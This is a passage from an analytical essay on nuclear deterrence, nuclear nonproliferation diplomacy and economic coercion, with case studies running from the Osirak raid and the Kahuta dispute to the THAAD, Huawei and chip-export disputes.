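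By Reiter's figures, the Iraqi programme grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein brought back a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disperse their new plants and hide the heat they gave off.

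Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best, points out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Without Osirak, it had to enrich uranium, which proved slow and difficult. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by then anyway, because its scientists had not solved several weapon design problems. He also cites an estimate that, without the Gulf War, Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

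Drawing on newer Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced it onto a slower technical route. Reiter dates the Iraqi effort earlier, to an order that Saddam gave his scientists in 1979. Both agree that Iraq tried harder after the raid. The raid's contribution to the programme's growth is less certain, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran.

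According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression "without something to deter them with". Iraq's inability to hit back had made the raid easier for Israel and gave Iraq a stronger reason to want a bomb.

### India and Pakistan, 1983–88

In 1981, the year of the Osirak raid, the Indian Air Force studied whether it could attack Kahuta, Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, according to Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*. Planning was more advanced by February 1983, when Indian officers secretly went to Israel to buy equipment for jamming Kahuta's air defences, according to a book summarised in Dawn's *Israel planned to hit Kahuta from India's Jamnagar base*.

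That autumn, Munir Ahmad Khan, head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, met Raja Ramanna, head of India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, in Vienna. Khan told him that if India hit Kahuta, Pakistan would attack Trombay, the site of Ramanna's centre. According to the book, India then suspended its plans, and Israel offered to carry out the raid itself from Indian bases.

Trombay was an unrelated asset, since losing it would not have slowed Pakistan's programme, but it closely resembled Kahuta, the plant the threat was meant to protect. Schelling's point about reprisals applies here, because nobody in Delhi could have mistaken the reason for an attack on Trombay. An exchange of strikes would also have hurt India more than Pakistan. Trombay has reactors, whose used fuel is far more radioactive than the uranium handled at Kahuta, and it lies on the edge of Bombay, one of the world's largest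 cities. The area around Kahuta is more thinly populated.

The evidence that this warning stopped an Indian attack is weak. Dawn's *Threat to destroy Indian N-plant stopped attack on Kahuta* gives a Pakistani insider's version in which a different official delivers the message and his Indian counterpart answers, "No brother, we know your capability". Pakistanis who remember giving the warning also have an interest in believing that it worked. American documents from the time are more useful. In August 1984 a CIA official warned that an Indian strike was "a near-term possibility" and predicted that Pakistan would respond by attacking Indian nuclear facilities, probably starting a full-scale war. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) includes the CIA warning among other declassified papers.

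The CIA therefore expected the retaliation Pakistan had threatened. But months after the Vienna meeting, it also thought India might attack anyway. In September American officials drafted talking points in which they called Indian military action "likely" at some point and offered to help deter India if Pakistan moved towards putting its nuclear plants under international safeguards. Either the warning had not dissuaded India, or Washington did not know that it had. India also had to consider the danger of a wider war and the American reaction.

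Pakistan's position grew stronger as its programme advanced. In a 1987 interview, A. Q. Khan, the head of the Kahuta laboratory, claimed that Pakistan had enriched uranium to weapons grade and made nuclear weapons. The interview appeared after a military confrontation with India had eased, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), and Pakistani officials were embarrassed and had Khan deny it.

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. It took effect in January 1991. They have exchanged lists of the covered sites and their locations every January since 1992, including after they fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999.

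Several features of the dispute made such a rule possible. Each state had a nuclear programme and opposed the other's, so each received the same protection that it gave. The rule was also clear, since an attack on a reactor is hard to mistake for anything else. India had rejected Pakistani proposals for mutual inspections, but this agreement required only a list of nuclear sites. A government could leave a secret plant off the list, although the agreement might then not protect that plant in practice.

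The agreement made nuclear sites less likely targets but did not limit the work done inside them. India and Pakistan both continued their programmes and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The agreement also left them free to threaten each other's cities, ports and armies.

### North Korea, 1994

General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, thought Osirak was a misleading precedent for an attack on Yongbyon. Reiter quotes him as warning, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south."

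The American journalist Don Oberdorfer reported American commanders' estimates of the casualties in a war in his 1997 history *The Two Koreas*. In May 1994 Perry and the generals told President Bill Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days. Luck estimated that a full-scale war would kill up to a million people, including 80,000 to 100,000 Americans. The figures are hard to compare because the first includes the wounded but leaves out civilians, while the second counts only deaths but covers a whole war.

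Both estimates came from the people who would have had to fight, who probably had a strong sense of the danger. The estimates were also for a general war, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened if North Korea had shelled Seoul for a day and stopped. A full invasion would probably have ended in the destruction of the North Korean government, so its leaders had a reason to respond on a smaller scale or not at all. Still, even a one-in-ten chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 100,000 lives.

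Seoul's exposure to retaliation therefore helps explain why the United States did not bomb Yongbyon. Perry gave that explanation many years later, but the South Korean defence minister's warning to him and the casualty estimates date from the crisis.

Despite the threat to Seoul, the United States kept seeking sanctions, which North Korea had said it would treat as an act of war. On 16 June Clinton's advisers were also discussing sending reinforcements to South Korea, which North Korea might have taken as preparation for an attack. During their meeting, former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to freeze the programme. Without that call, sanctions and troop movements might have led to a war that neither side wanted.

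In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its reactor and plutonium extraction plant, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two modern power reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, and to supply fuel oil until the first was ready. The threat to Seoul could not have produced this agreement alone, because the freeze required each side to offer something.

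The two explanations also depend on each other. Washington might have bombed Yongbyon before Carter arrived if Seoul had been out of range. If North Korea had refused to negotiate, the danger to Seoul would still have made a strike unattractive, but the programme would have kept producing plutonium. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* cites the Agreed Framework as evidence that engagement works better than isolation. America's willingness to use pressure may also have helped, since North Korea could see the sanctions and reinforcements coming.

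### Few cases and several causes

In four of these five cases, the programme's owner could have hit something valuable in return, and nobody attacked. The exception was Iraq, which had very little within reach and whose reactor Israel bombed. This pattern fits the theory that an owner can protect a programme by threatening something else, but with only five cases it could easily be a coincidence, especially since the strike on Iraq was also the only one that Israel planned to carry out alone.

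In other cases, states attacked despite the risk of retaliation. Israel bombed an alleged reactor in Syria in 2007, although Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, and Iran's ability to hit back did not prevent later strikes on its nuclear programme. The ability to retaliate may therefore make an attack less likely without ruling it out.

The evidence for this explanation also varies across the four cases of restraint. It is strongest for North Korea, because the official who rejected the strike gave the danger to Seoul as the reason. For India, there are second-hand reports of a warning and a pause, but American documents suggest the danger continued. American papers on China in 1964 mention retaliation against Taiwan, but they give at least as much weight to poor intelligence and the lack of Soviet help. In 1969 there may have been no planned attack for China to deter.

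The archives are also biased towards disputes in which governments planned strikes, or at least discussed them. If an owner's threat was so frightening that no challenger drew up a plan, there may be no file. The record would then omit some of the most successful threats, as well as programmes that nobody attacked because nobody feared them.

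## Allies that threatened to withdraw protection and money

The United States has tried to stop allies as well as enemies from building nuclear weapons. A patron, meaning a state that protects or pays for a weaker one, can put pressure on its client by ending its supply of troops, weapons, loans or reactor fuel, which the client may value more than the programme. Unlike an air raid, this kills nobody and may save the patron money.

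Clients often want a bomb because they doubt their patron's protection, and a threat to withdraw it may deepen that doubt. By the earlier arithmetic, a client that values its programme at 40 and the protection at 100 will stop if doing so cuts the chance of losing the protection from 50 percent to 5, an expected gain of 45. But if the threat leads the client to see a 15 percent chance of being abandoned even after complying, the expected gain from stopping falls to 35. A bomb of its own also becomes more valuable, say 50, so the client keeps building. Threatening to cut off a loan avoids this problem because losing a loan leaves the client no more exposed to invasion.

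### Israel, 1963

France helped Israel build a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and supplied uranium for it, so the United States had little to withhold from the programme itself. American scientists toured the site in 1961 and 1962. According to *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, by Cohen and Burr, the tours were stage-managed and the second lasted 45 minutes. In January 1963 American intelligence estimated that the reactor could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

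That April, Kennedy asked for two visits a year. The interval mattered because a research reactor needs new fuel about every two years, whereas an operator making plutonium for weapons would change the fuel about every six months. In letters published by the National Security Archive, David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, avoided the subject. He wrote instead about Arab threats and the danger of another Holocaust, and asked for an American security guarantee. Kennedy refused because he thought it would damage relations with the Arab states.

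In May Kennedy warned that American support for Israel would be "seriously jeopardized in the public opinion of this country" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned in June, before the ambassador could deliver another letter that repeated the warning without mentioning public opinion. His successor, Levi Eshkol, received almost the same letter within ten days of taking office. Eshkol told the ambassador that he was surprised and that Israel would do what it had to for its security. The ambassador replied that the warning was "factual", since critics of close relations with Israel could make trouble.

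After seven weeks Eshkol agreed in principle to regular visits, but not to two a year. Kennedy did not mention the difference in his reply. American scientists inspected Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969, and Israel became able to build nuclear weapons during the same decade.

Kennedy had used his threat to demand information, so Eshkol could give him some and keep building. The visits were also a poor way to get that information. The US Atomic Energy Commission had warned beforehand that visitors would need the reactor's internal records to rule out military use of its fuel. A bomb would also require a plant to extract the plutonium, and American intelligence did not know whether Israel had one. On the first visit, in January 1964, the Israelis said they had delayed building a pilot plant. In 1986 a former Dimona technician, Mordechai Vanunu, revealed that there was a full-scale plant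 underground. Kennedy had died before the first visit, and Lyndon Johnson was less eager to confront Israel.

A stronger threat might not have worked either. Robert Komer, a White House adviser, thought Israel would continue unless it got a security guarantee. But Ben-Gurion had said that no guarantee or alliance would be enough without independent strength. Eshkol asked Washington not to tell Egypt about the visits, because he preferred to keep its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, unsure whether Israel was working on a bomb. The ambassador pointed out that Nasser might then attack first.

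### South Korea, 1974–76

Park Chung-hee, South Korea's leader, started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) follows the American response through declassified cables. In April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with a French company for a small plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korean officials said the plant was for training. The South Korean ambassador admitted that the point was "devastating" when an American official told him that a year of uninterrupted operation could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

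Washington demanded that South Korea cancel the contract. Its most concrete threat was to withhold $249 million in credits for Kori-2, a nuclear power station. Without the station, South Korea would have had less electricity, but its weapons programme would hardly have slowed, because Seoul had accepted that Washington could veto the extraction of plutonium from the fuel of American-supplied reactors.

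American officials were less sure what to do about the alliance. In July 1975 two White House advisers, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, objected that the State Department's plan assumed the defence relationship could be kept out of the dispute. In their memo, which is in a collection published by the Wilson Center, they predicted that Seoul would probably postpone the plant to protect its power stations but would still have its original reasons for wanting a bomb.

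The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, delivered the demand in August. According to a cable published by the National Security Archive, South Korean officials had still not told Park by 4 September, because they feared his reaction. They offered American technicians unlimited access to the plant, but Washington did not want a plutonium plant on the Korean peninsula at all. South Korea's acting foreign minister refused to cancel in September and again in October, and complained that nobody had stopped Japan from building a much larger plant.

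In *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) advised Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in November to keep up the pressure, because they saw "an element of bluff" in the refusals. They recommended warning South Korea specifically that it would lose the credits, and expressly ruled out threats to the security relationship. The wording was broader by 19 December, when Kissinger told Sneider in a cable, the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), to see Park as soon as possible if Seoul still had not agreed to cancel. Kissinger wrote that the question was whether South Korea would put at risk both American nuclear assistance and "mutuality of interest". According to Oberdorfer's history, Sneider put it more plainly that month, asking whether Seoul would jeopardise a partnership that included security.

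South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976. According to a 1978 CIA report, summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park did so to avoid friction with the United States. He suspended the weapons programme only in December 1976, under further American pressure.

However, Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, give France much of the credit. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted American help with missiles and computers, and withheld his approval for the plant. In December 1975 the French company explained the delay to the South Koreans, who eventually concluded that France would not honour the contract. If so, Park was giving up a plant that he no longer expected to get. Canada was also using a reactor sale as leverage. All this pressure peaked within a few weeks, so it is hard to say how much the threat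 to the credits or the alliance contributed.

Reassurance may have helped too. Choi and Lee note that President Ford promised to keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea, as Park had wanted. In June 1975 Park told *The Washington Post* that his country would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost American nuclear protection. Some historians therefore think he was using the programme as a bargaining chip that he was willing to give up. He also got his power station, which began commercial operation in 1983.

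### Taiwan, 1976–77 and 1988

Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons and for fuel for the nuclear power stations it was building, and it had few other suppliers. It also had a Canadian research reactor similar to the one in which India had made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. In September 1976, after press reports that Taiwan was secretly extracting plutonium, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised Washington that it would not do so. American experts who visited early the next year were not reassured.

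The Carter administration then demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, dismantle its plutonium laboratory and end related research. It warned that it would otherwise stop nuclear cooperation and that the wider relationship would suffer. Taiwan complied, and Washington later allowed it to restart the reactor.

In 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing, and its defence treaty with Taiwan ended a year later. Taiwan lost its formal defence guarantee for reasons unrelated to its nuclear programme, and it secretly resumed work on nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

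Washington knew about this work because Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was a CIA informant. He left for the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and American officials took their evidence to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Lee agreed to close the reactor permanently, and the United States removed the heavy water the reactor needed to run.

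Taiwan gave way even though the treaty had ended, probably because it still depended on American weapons and reactor fuel that were hard to replace. Choi and Lee also cite Etel Solingen's argument that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear weapons programmes because they relied on a world market led by the United States and could have lost access to it.

### Pakistan, 1979–90

In April 1979 the Carter administration suspended most aid to Pakistan because of the uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as American law required. Washington wanted Pakistan to stop enriching uranium or accept international inspections, but Pakistan's leader, General Zia ul-Haq, did neither.

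That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States wanted to arm the Afghan resistance, and the best supply route ran through Pakistan. Within days Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to him that concern about the spread of nuclear weapons could no longer dictate security policy towards Pakistan. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion in aid over six years and to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the law that had stopped the aid.

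Pakistan now controlled a supply route that the United States badly wanted to keep open. Zia did not need to threaten to close it, because American officials could see that a quarrel might lead him to do so. In September 1984 Reagan wrote to him that enriching uranium above 5 percent, a level far below weapons grade, would endanger American aid. Pakistan exceeded that limit, and the aid continued.

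In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which barred aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The Reagan administration had accepted it as an alternative to a stricter proposal. Because the condition was possession of a device, Pakistan could enrich uranium and make components without clearly violating it. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, made the certification every year until 1989, despite growing evidence about the programme.

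Bush refused to sign in October 1990. The United States stopped the aid and kept F-16s for which Pakistan had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars. The United States needed Pakistan less after the Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989, but this does not fully explain the refusal, because Bush had signed once more eight months after the withdrawal. By 1990 American intelligence was also reporting further progress towards a bomb. The cut came too late to prevent one, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

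### Dependence, credibility and verification

| Case | How much the client depended on Washington | Was the threat believable? | Could Washington check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Partly; the reactor was French | Enough to obtain visits | Poorly | Israel got the bomb |
| South Korea | Heavily, for defence and reactors | Yes for the credits, less so for the alliance | Fairly well, for the French plant | Seoul cancelled the plant and later suspended the programme |
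| Taiwan | Heavily, with few alternatives | Yes | Well, with an informant | Taiwan dismantled its facilities |
| Pakistan | For money and weapons, but Washington also needed Pakistan | Not during the Afghan war | Fairly well, through intelligence | Pakistan got the bomb |

The two clients that depended most on the United States gave up their programmes, but dependence was not the only difference between them and the others. South Korea was trying to buy its plant from a country that Washington could persuade to withdraw, whereas Israel and Pakistan already had much of what they needed. The four cases are unusual because all these clients had started programmes despite the risk of American displeasure. Nicholas Miller's statistics suggest that the threat of sanctions works mainly by discouraging dependent states from starting.

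American officials often presented a threat as something other Americans would carry out. The ambassador in Israel talked about critics at home, and officials in Seoul could truthfully say that Congress was likely to reject the credits. This made the threat easier to believe, because the president could not simply overrule Congress to save a friendship. It may also have made the threat less insulting. The Pressler Amendment was meant to have a similar effect, but it did not work well because it let the president decide whether the law applied, and he had strong reasons to keep the aid flowing.

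A threat to abandon an ally altogether is harder to believe, because the patron protects the ally partly for its own benefit. If the United States had abandoned South Korea for seeking a nuclear bomb, it would have weakened its own position in Asia and given Seoul a stronger reason to build one.

Good intelligence mattered only when the United States was willing to act on it. In Taiwan, an informant revealed the secret work in time for the United States to stop it. In Pakistan, American intelligence agencies knew a great deal, but this mainly made the annual certificates harder to defend. The French supplier could confirm that South Korea had cancelled a contract, but it was harder to confirm that nobody in the country was still working on a bomb.

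## Retaliation in disputes over missile defence, telecoms and chips

When the United States pressed its allies to give up nuclear programmes, it could threaten to withhold loans, fuel or protection. A rival has less support to withhold, but it may be able to stop buying the other side's goods, cut off its raw materials or detain its citizens. Russia and China have used or threatened such measures, and missiles too, in disputes over missile defence, telephone networks and computer chips. None of these disputes led to fighting.

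In the three disputes over missile defence, a challenger tried to stop an American programme or keep other countries out of it. In the disputes over Huawei and chips, China was the owner and was protecting an industry it backs.

### Russia and the European missile shield

In 2007 the United States announced plans to put missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against Iran. Russia objected that they would upset the nuclear balance between the two countries. According to Harvey's *Obama Shifts Gears on Missile Defense*, Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, understood that Russia also feared that the Americans might secretly put nuclear warheads on the interceptors, which could then hit Russia with almost no warning, and that the radar would let them see deep into Russian territory.

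On 5 November 2008, the day after Barack Obama won the American presidential election, President Dmitry Medvedev announced Russia's response to the US missile defence shield. *Russian President Dmitry Medvedev on new deployments to counter US missile defence* (2008) contains the text. Russia would station Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, "to be able, if necessary, to neutralise the missile defence system". It would also jam the shield's electronics and keep three missile regiments it had planned to stand down. Medvedev blamed the shield, foreign bases around Russia and NATO's expansion, and said Russia had been "forced to take these measures".

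Russia's stated target was the missile defence programme. Arms Control Wonk's *Medvedev's Welcome to Obama* (2008) put the Iskander's range at about 300 km and inferred that Russia meant to destroy the interceptors near Słupsk, in northern Poland. But a truck-mounted missile can be aimed at anything in range, and The Independent later noted that this included large parts of Poland and the Baltic states, so the threat also extended to towns and bases unrelated to the shield.

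At first the threat seemed to work. In January 2009 a Russian military official said Moscow had suspended its plan to put missiles in Kaliningrad because the new American administration was not pushing ahead with the missile shield, according to DW's *Mending Ties* (2009). On 17 September Obama cancelled the Polish and Czech sites. Eight days later Medvedev said he would call off the deployment, according to The Financial Express' *Russia won't put missiles in Kaliningrad* (2009).

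Gates denied that the cancellation was a concession. On the day it was announced, he said that new intelligence and better technology had driven the decision "almost exclusively". Three days later he went further, writing that Russia's attitude had "played no part" in his recommendation, according to RIA Novosti's *U.S. missile defense reversal no concession to Russia* (2009). A government that had given way would probably have denied it too, so the replacement plan is better evidence. American intelligence now thought that Iran's shorter-range missiles were developing faster than expected and its long-range ones more slowly. The new interceptors suited the shorter-range threat, would be ready six or seven years sooner, and would eventually stand at two land bases in Europe. A government trying to satisfy Moscow would hardly have chosen this plan. The chief of Russia's general staff said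 that his attitude to everything related to missile defence was still "negative", according to NTI.

Medvedev renewed the Kaliningrad threat in November 2011, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2011). Russia sent Iskanders there temporarily in 2016 and, according to CSIS's *Russia Deploys Iskander Missiles to Kaliningrad*, permanently in 2018. By then it was citing NATO's build-up near its borders as the reason. OSW's *Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad* (2016) describes the shield as an excuse for a rearmament that Russia had been planning since 2006. If that is right, Moscow was offering to forgo a deployment it intended to make eventually, and its assurance was worth little. The United States also eventually placed interceptors in Poland, at a base near Słupsk that NATO declared ready in 2024.

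### Danish warships

In August 2014 Denmark agreed to contribute at least one frigate with an advanced radar to the missile shield. On 21 March 2015 Mikhail Vanin, the Russian ambassador, wrote in a Danish newspaper that if Denmark joined, "Danish warships become targets for Russian nuclear missiles" (DW, *Russia threatens Denmark over missile shield*, 2015). He added that the country would "lose both money and security" (CPH Post, *Danish warships could become legitimate nuclear targets warns Russian ambassador*, 2015).

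A frigate carrying one of the shield's radars would be part of the programme, but Vanin's wording also covered the rest of the navy.

The Danish foreign minister said that Vanin had "crossed the line" (The Moscow Times, *Danish Minister Calls Out Russia on Nuclear Weapons Threat*, 2015), and Denmark went ahead. By April 2016 it had hired a defence company to advise on the upgrade, which was expected to cost $100–150 million (Defense News, *Denmark progresses in NATO ballistic missile defense role*, 2016). But in June 2025 Denmark's chief of defence recommended dropping a planned upgrade of the frigates' sensors and fire control. Nielsen's *Danish Chief of Defence recommends abandoning frigate upgrade* attributes this to the upgrade's cost, the navy's plan to buy new frigates, and faults that had disabled one ship's missiles for half an hour in the Red Sea.

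The threat was weak because staying out of the shield would have made Danish warships little safer. In peacetime, Russia was very unlikely to fire a nuclear missile at a NATO ship over a radar. In a war with NATO, it would have had reason to attack Danish warships whether or not they carried such a radar.

### South Korea and the THAAD radar

China put much more pressure on South Korea. In July 2016 Seoul and Washington announced that the United States would station a THAAD battery there. THAAD shoots down ballistic missiles as they descend, and the two governments said the battery was for defence against North Korea. Beijing objected mainly to the radar, which it feared could see into China and weaken its nuclear deterrent. In February, China's ambassador had warned a South Korean opposition leader that the deployment would put relations at risk, according to CFR.

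The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* sorts the retaliation by how strong the evidence of official direction is. The evidence is strongest for three targets:

- **Lotte**, a South Korean conglomerate, had given up land for the battery. By August 2017 Chinese officials had closed 74 of its 112 supermarkets in China, mostly for alleged breaches of fire safety rules. Lotte closed another 13 itself and left the Chinese supermarket business the next year.
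- **Tourism** lost nearly half its Chinese visitors in 2017. Officials told travel agencies in person to cancel group tours after 15 March, or face fines or the loss of their licences.
- **Entertainment** companies found that concerts fell through, television programmes no longer won approval and new video games got no licences. These instructions also appear to have been oral.

The evidence is weaker for other industries. Hyundai and Kia's sales in China fell by more than 30 percent, but consumer boycotts were probably the immediate cause, and the two carmakers had already been losing ground to local rivals. China limited its electric-car subsidies to models without South Korean batteries, which may have been retaliation or a convenient way to help Chinese battery makers.

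Estimates of the damage vary. The budget office of South Korea's parliament put the loss to tourism at 7.5 trillion won ($6.8 billion) for the first nine months of 2017, according to The Korea Times' *Damage from China's ban on South Korean tours estimated at 7.5* (2020). The Hyundai Research Institute projected a loss of $7.5 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP, for the whole economy, but the Asan Forum cites the same institute's figure of $15.6 billion for the loss of Chinese tourists alone. One of the institute's researchers later told Asia Times that the exact damage was very hard to measure. Lotte lost about $1.8 billion in 2017, or $2.2 billion by the estimate in Jamestown Foundation's *Back to Normal?*.

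The institute projected that China would lose 1.1 trillion won, or 0.01 percent of its GDP, according to Customs Today's *South Korea China to be affected by THAAD fallout*. As a share of GDP, South Korea stood to lose fifty times as much.

China limited its own losses by choosing targets that its people could easily do without. Chinese tourists who could not visit Seoul could go to Japan, and shoppers whose Lotte supermarket closed could use another. China did not restrict imports of South Korean chips, which its factories could not have replaced so easily. Cutting off that trade would have put the most pressure on Seoul, but it would also have idled Chinese assembly lines. South Korea's chip exports to China more than doubled in value between 2016 and 2017, and its total exports there rose.

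On 30 October 2017 Seoul announced what became known as the "three noes". It would not accept more THAAD batteries, join an American regional missile defence system or enter a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan. The next day Seoul and Beijing agreed to return relations to normal. The existing battery stayed. Its six launchers went to another South Korean base in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, and were back by June, according to The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026).

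North Korea's missile tests help explain why Seoul kept the battery. Moon Jae-in, who became president in May 2017, had criticised the hurried deployment and held up four of the six launchers, but he ordered them into place after North Korea tested long-range missiles that July. China was offering to restore trade but could not protect South Korea from those missiles. The "three noes" ruled out only steps that Seoul had not taken, and the next South Korean government said in 2022 that they did not bind it.

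Chinese pressure continued after the agreement. China at first allowed group tours only from Beijing and one province, and kept them out of Lotte's duty-free shops, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *South Korean Losses from China's THAAD Retaliation Continue to Grow*. In November 2026, nine years later, the two countries reached a trade agreement that should ease the limits on films and games. A South Korean official warned that it did not mean Korean singers could perform freely, as Ji (2026) reports in *Seoul sees Hallyu ban easing, but K-Pop concerts are another matter*.

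Beijing never admitted to organising the retaliation and attributed it to the "strong feelings" of the Chinese public. That made it harder for other governments to bring a legal case, but it also weakened China's assurance that the retaliation would end, because a government cannot formally lift a ban it denies imposing and outsiders cannot check whether it has done so. *Korean brands eye China comeback, but face tougher local rivals* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean companies still worry that the restrictions will return. Many have also lost their customers for good, since Chinese brands held 55.7 percent of China's beauty market by 2024.

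### Huawei, two Canadians and German cars

The United States tried to keep Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment, out of its allies' new 5G mobile networks because it feared that Beijing could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. China was trying to protect the company, which it regarded as a national champion.

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, at Vancouver airport. American prosecutors wanted to try her for misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. A week later China's foreign ministry demanded her release and warned Canada of serious consequences. On 10 December China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig, a former diplomat, and Michael Spavor, a businessman, and later charged them with spying.

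China also stopped buying canola seed from two large Canadian exporters in March 2019, saying it had found pests. The Canola Council of Canada, a trade body, put the cost at between C$1.5 billion and C$2.4 billion by August 2020. The Chinese ambassador had warned of "repercussions" if Canada banned Huawei from its 5G networks, so China was making demands about both a prisoner and Huawei's role in 5G.

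Officially, Beijing treated Meng's arrest as political persecution and the Canadians' cases as ordinary law enforcement. But in June 2020 a foreign ministry spokesman linked them, saying that ending her case could "open up space" for resolving theirs. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau refused, arguing that giving in would put other Canadians abroad at risk of arrest.

On 24 September 2021 Meng reached an agreement with the American prosecutors, who dropped their extradition request. She flew home, and within hours China let the two men leave after more than a thousand days in detention. Washington denied that it had made a trade. The timing suggests that the detentions at least affected how the case ended, though Meng also admitted to much of what the prosecutors alleged. A prisoner exchange is easier to arrange than a promise about a technology programme, because both sides can act on the same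 day and then have nothing left to enforce.

China gained less on the technology itself. Canada banned Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE from 5G networks in May 2022, eight months after China released the Canadian prisoners. Canada's closest intelligence partners had acted against Huawei years earlier, so fear for the prisoners may have delayed the decision while they were held.

Germany faced a milder threat. In December 2019 Wu Ken, China's ambassador, said there would be "consequences" if Germany excluded Huawei. According to the Asan Forum, he also said China might keep out German cars on safety grounds. He presented this as a comparison, arguing that if Germany could call Huawei equipment unsafe without proof, China could do the same to German cars. The example was still effective because Volkswagen was then delivering nearly two in every five of its vehicles in China.

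Germany did not ban Huawei at the time. A 2021 law let the government block equipment it distrusted. In July 2024, Germany's network operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and Chinese management software from the rest by the end of 2029. China does not seem to have acted on its hint about cars. The hint may have contributed to the long delay, but so did the operators, who did not want to pay to replace the large amount of Huawei equipment they had already installed.

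Sweden acted sooner, with its regulator excluding Huawei in October 2020. China's state-owned network operators then cut their orders from Ericsson, the Swedish company that makes similar equipment. Ericsson's sales in mainland China were 2.5 billion kronor lower in the second quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Its chief executive had lobbied against the exclusion, but Sweden kept it.

### American chips and Chinese minerals

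The largest of these disputes began on 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. It wanted to slow China's progress in military computing and AI. The chips and machines were inputs to the Chinese programme, so the controls could slow it whether or not Beijing changed its policy.

China could not respond to US chip controls in kind because the United States did not depend on Chinese chips, so it restricted minerals that the United States did depend on. In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips, radar and optical equipment. China produced about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls again, China banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States.

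Beijing presented the first step as a national security measure that was not aimed at any country, and the second as a response to Washington's misuse of trade for political ends. Neither step led Washington to loosen its controls. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent, a far smaller share than South Korea had been expected to lose in the dispute over THAAD.

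Rare earths gave China a stronger threat. These 17 metals go into the magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for seven of them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut its Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet engine parts to China.

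The two sides then bargained over all of this at once. In June they agreed to restore the supplies. In July Washington allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to resume sales to China of the H20, a less powerful version of its best chips that the Trump administration had blocked in April. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that this was part of the deal over magnets. It is the clearest case here of pressure on another sector changing a decision about technology. The change was limited, since Nvidia's best chips stayed off the Chinese market. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for it, and within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

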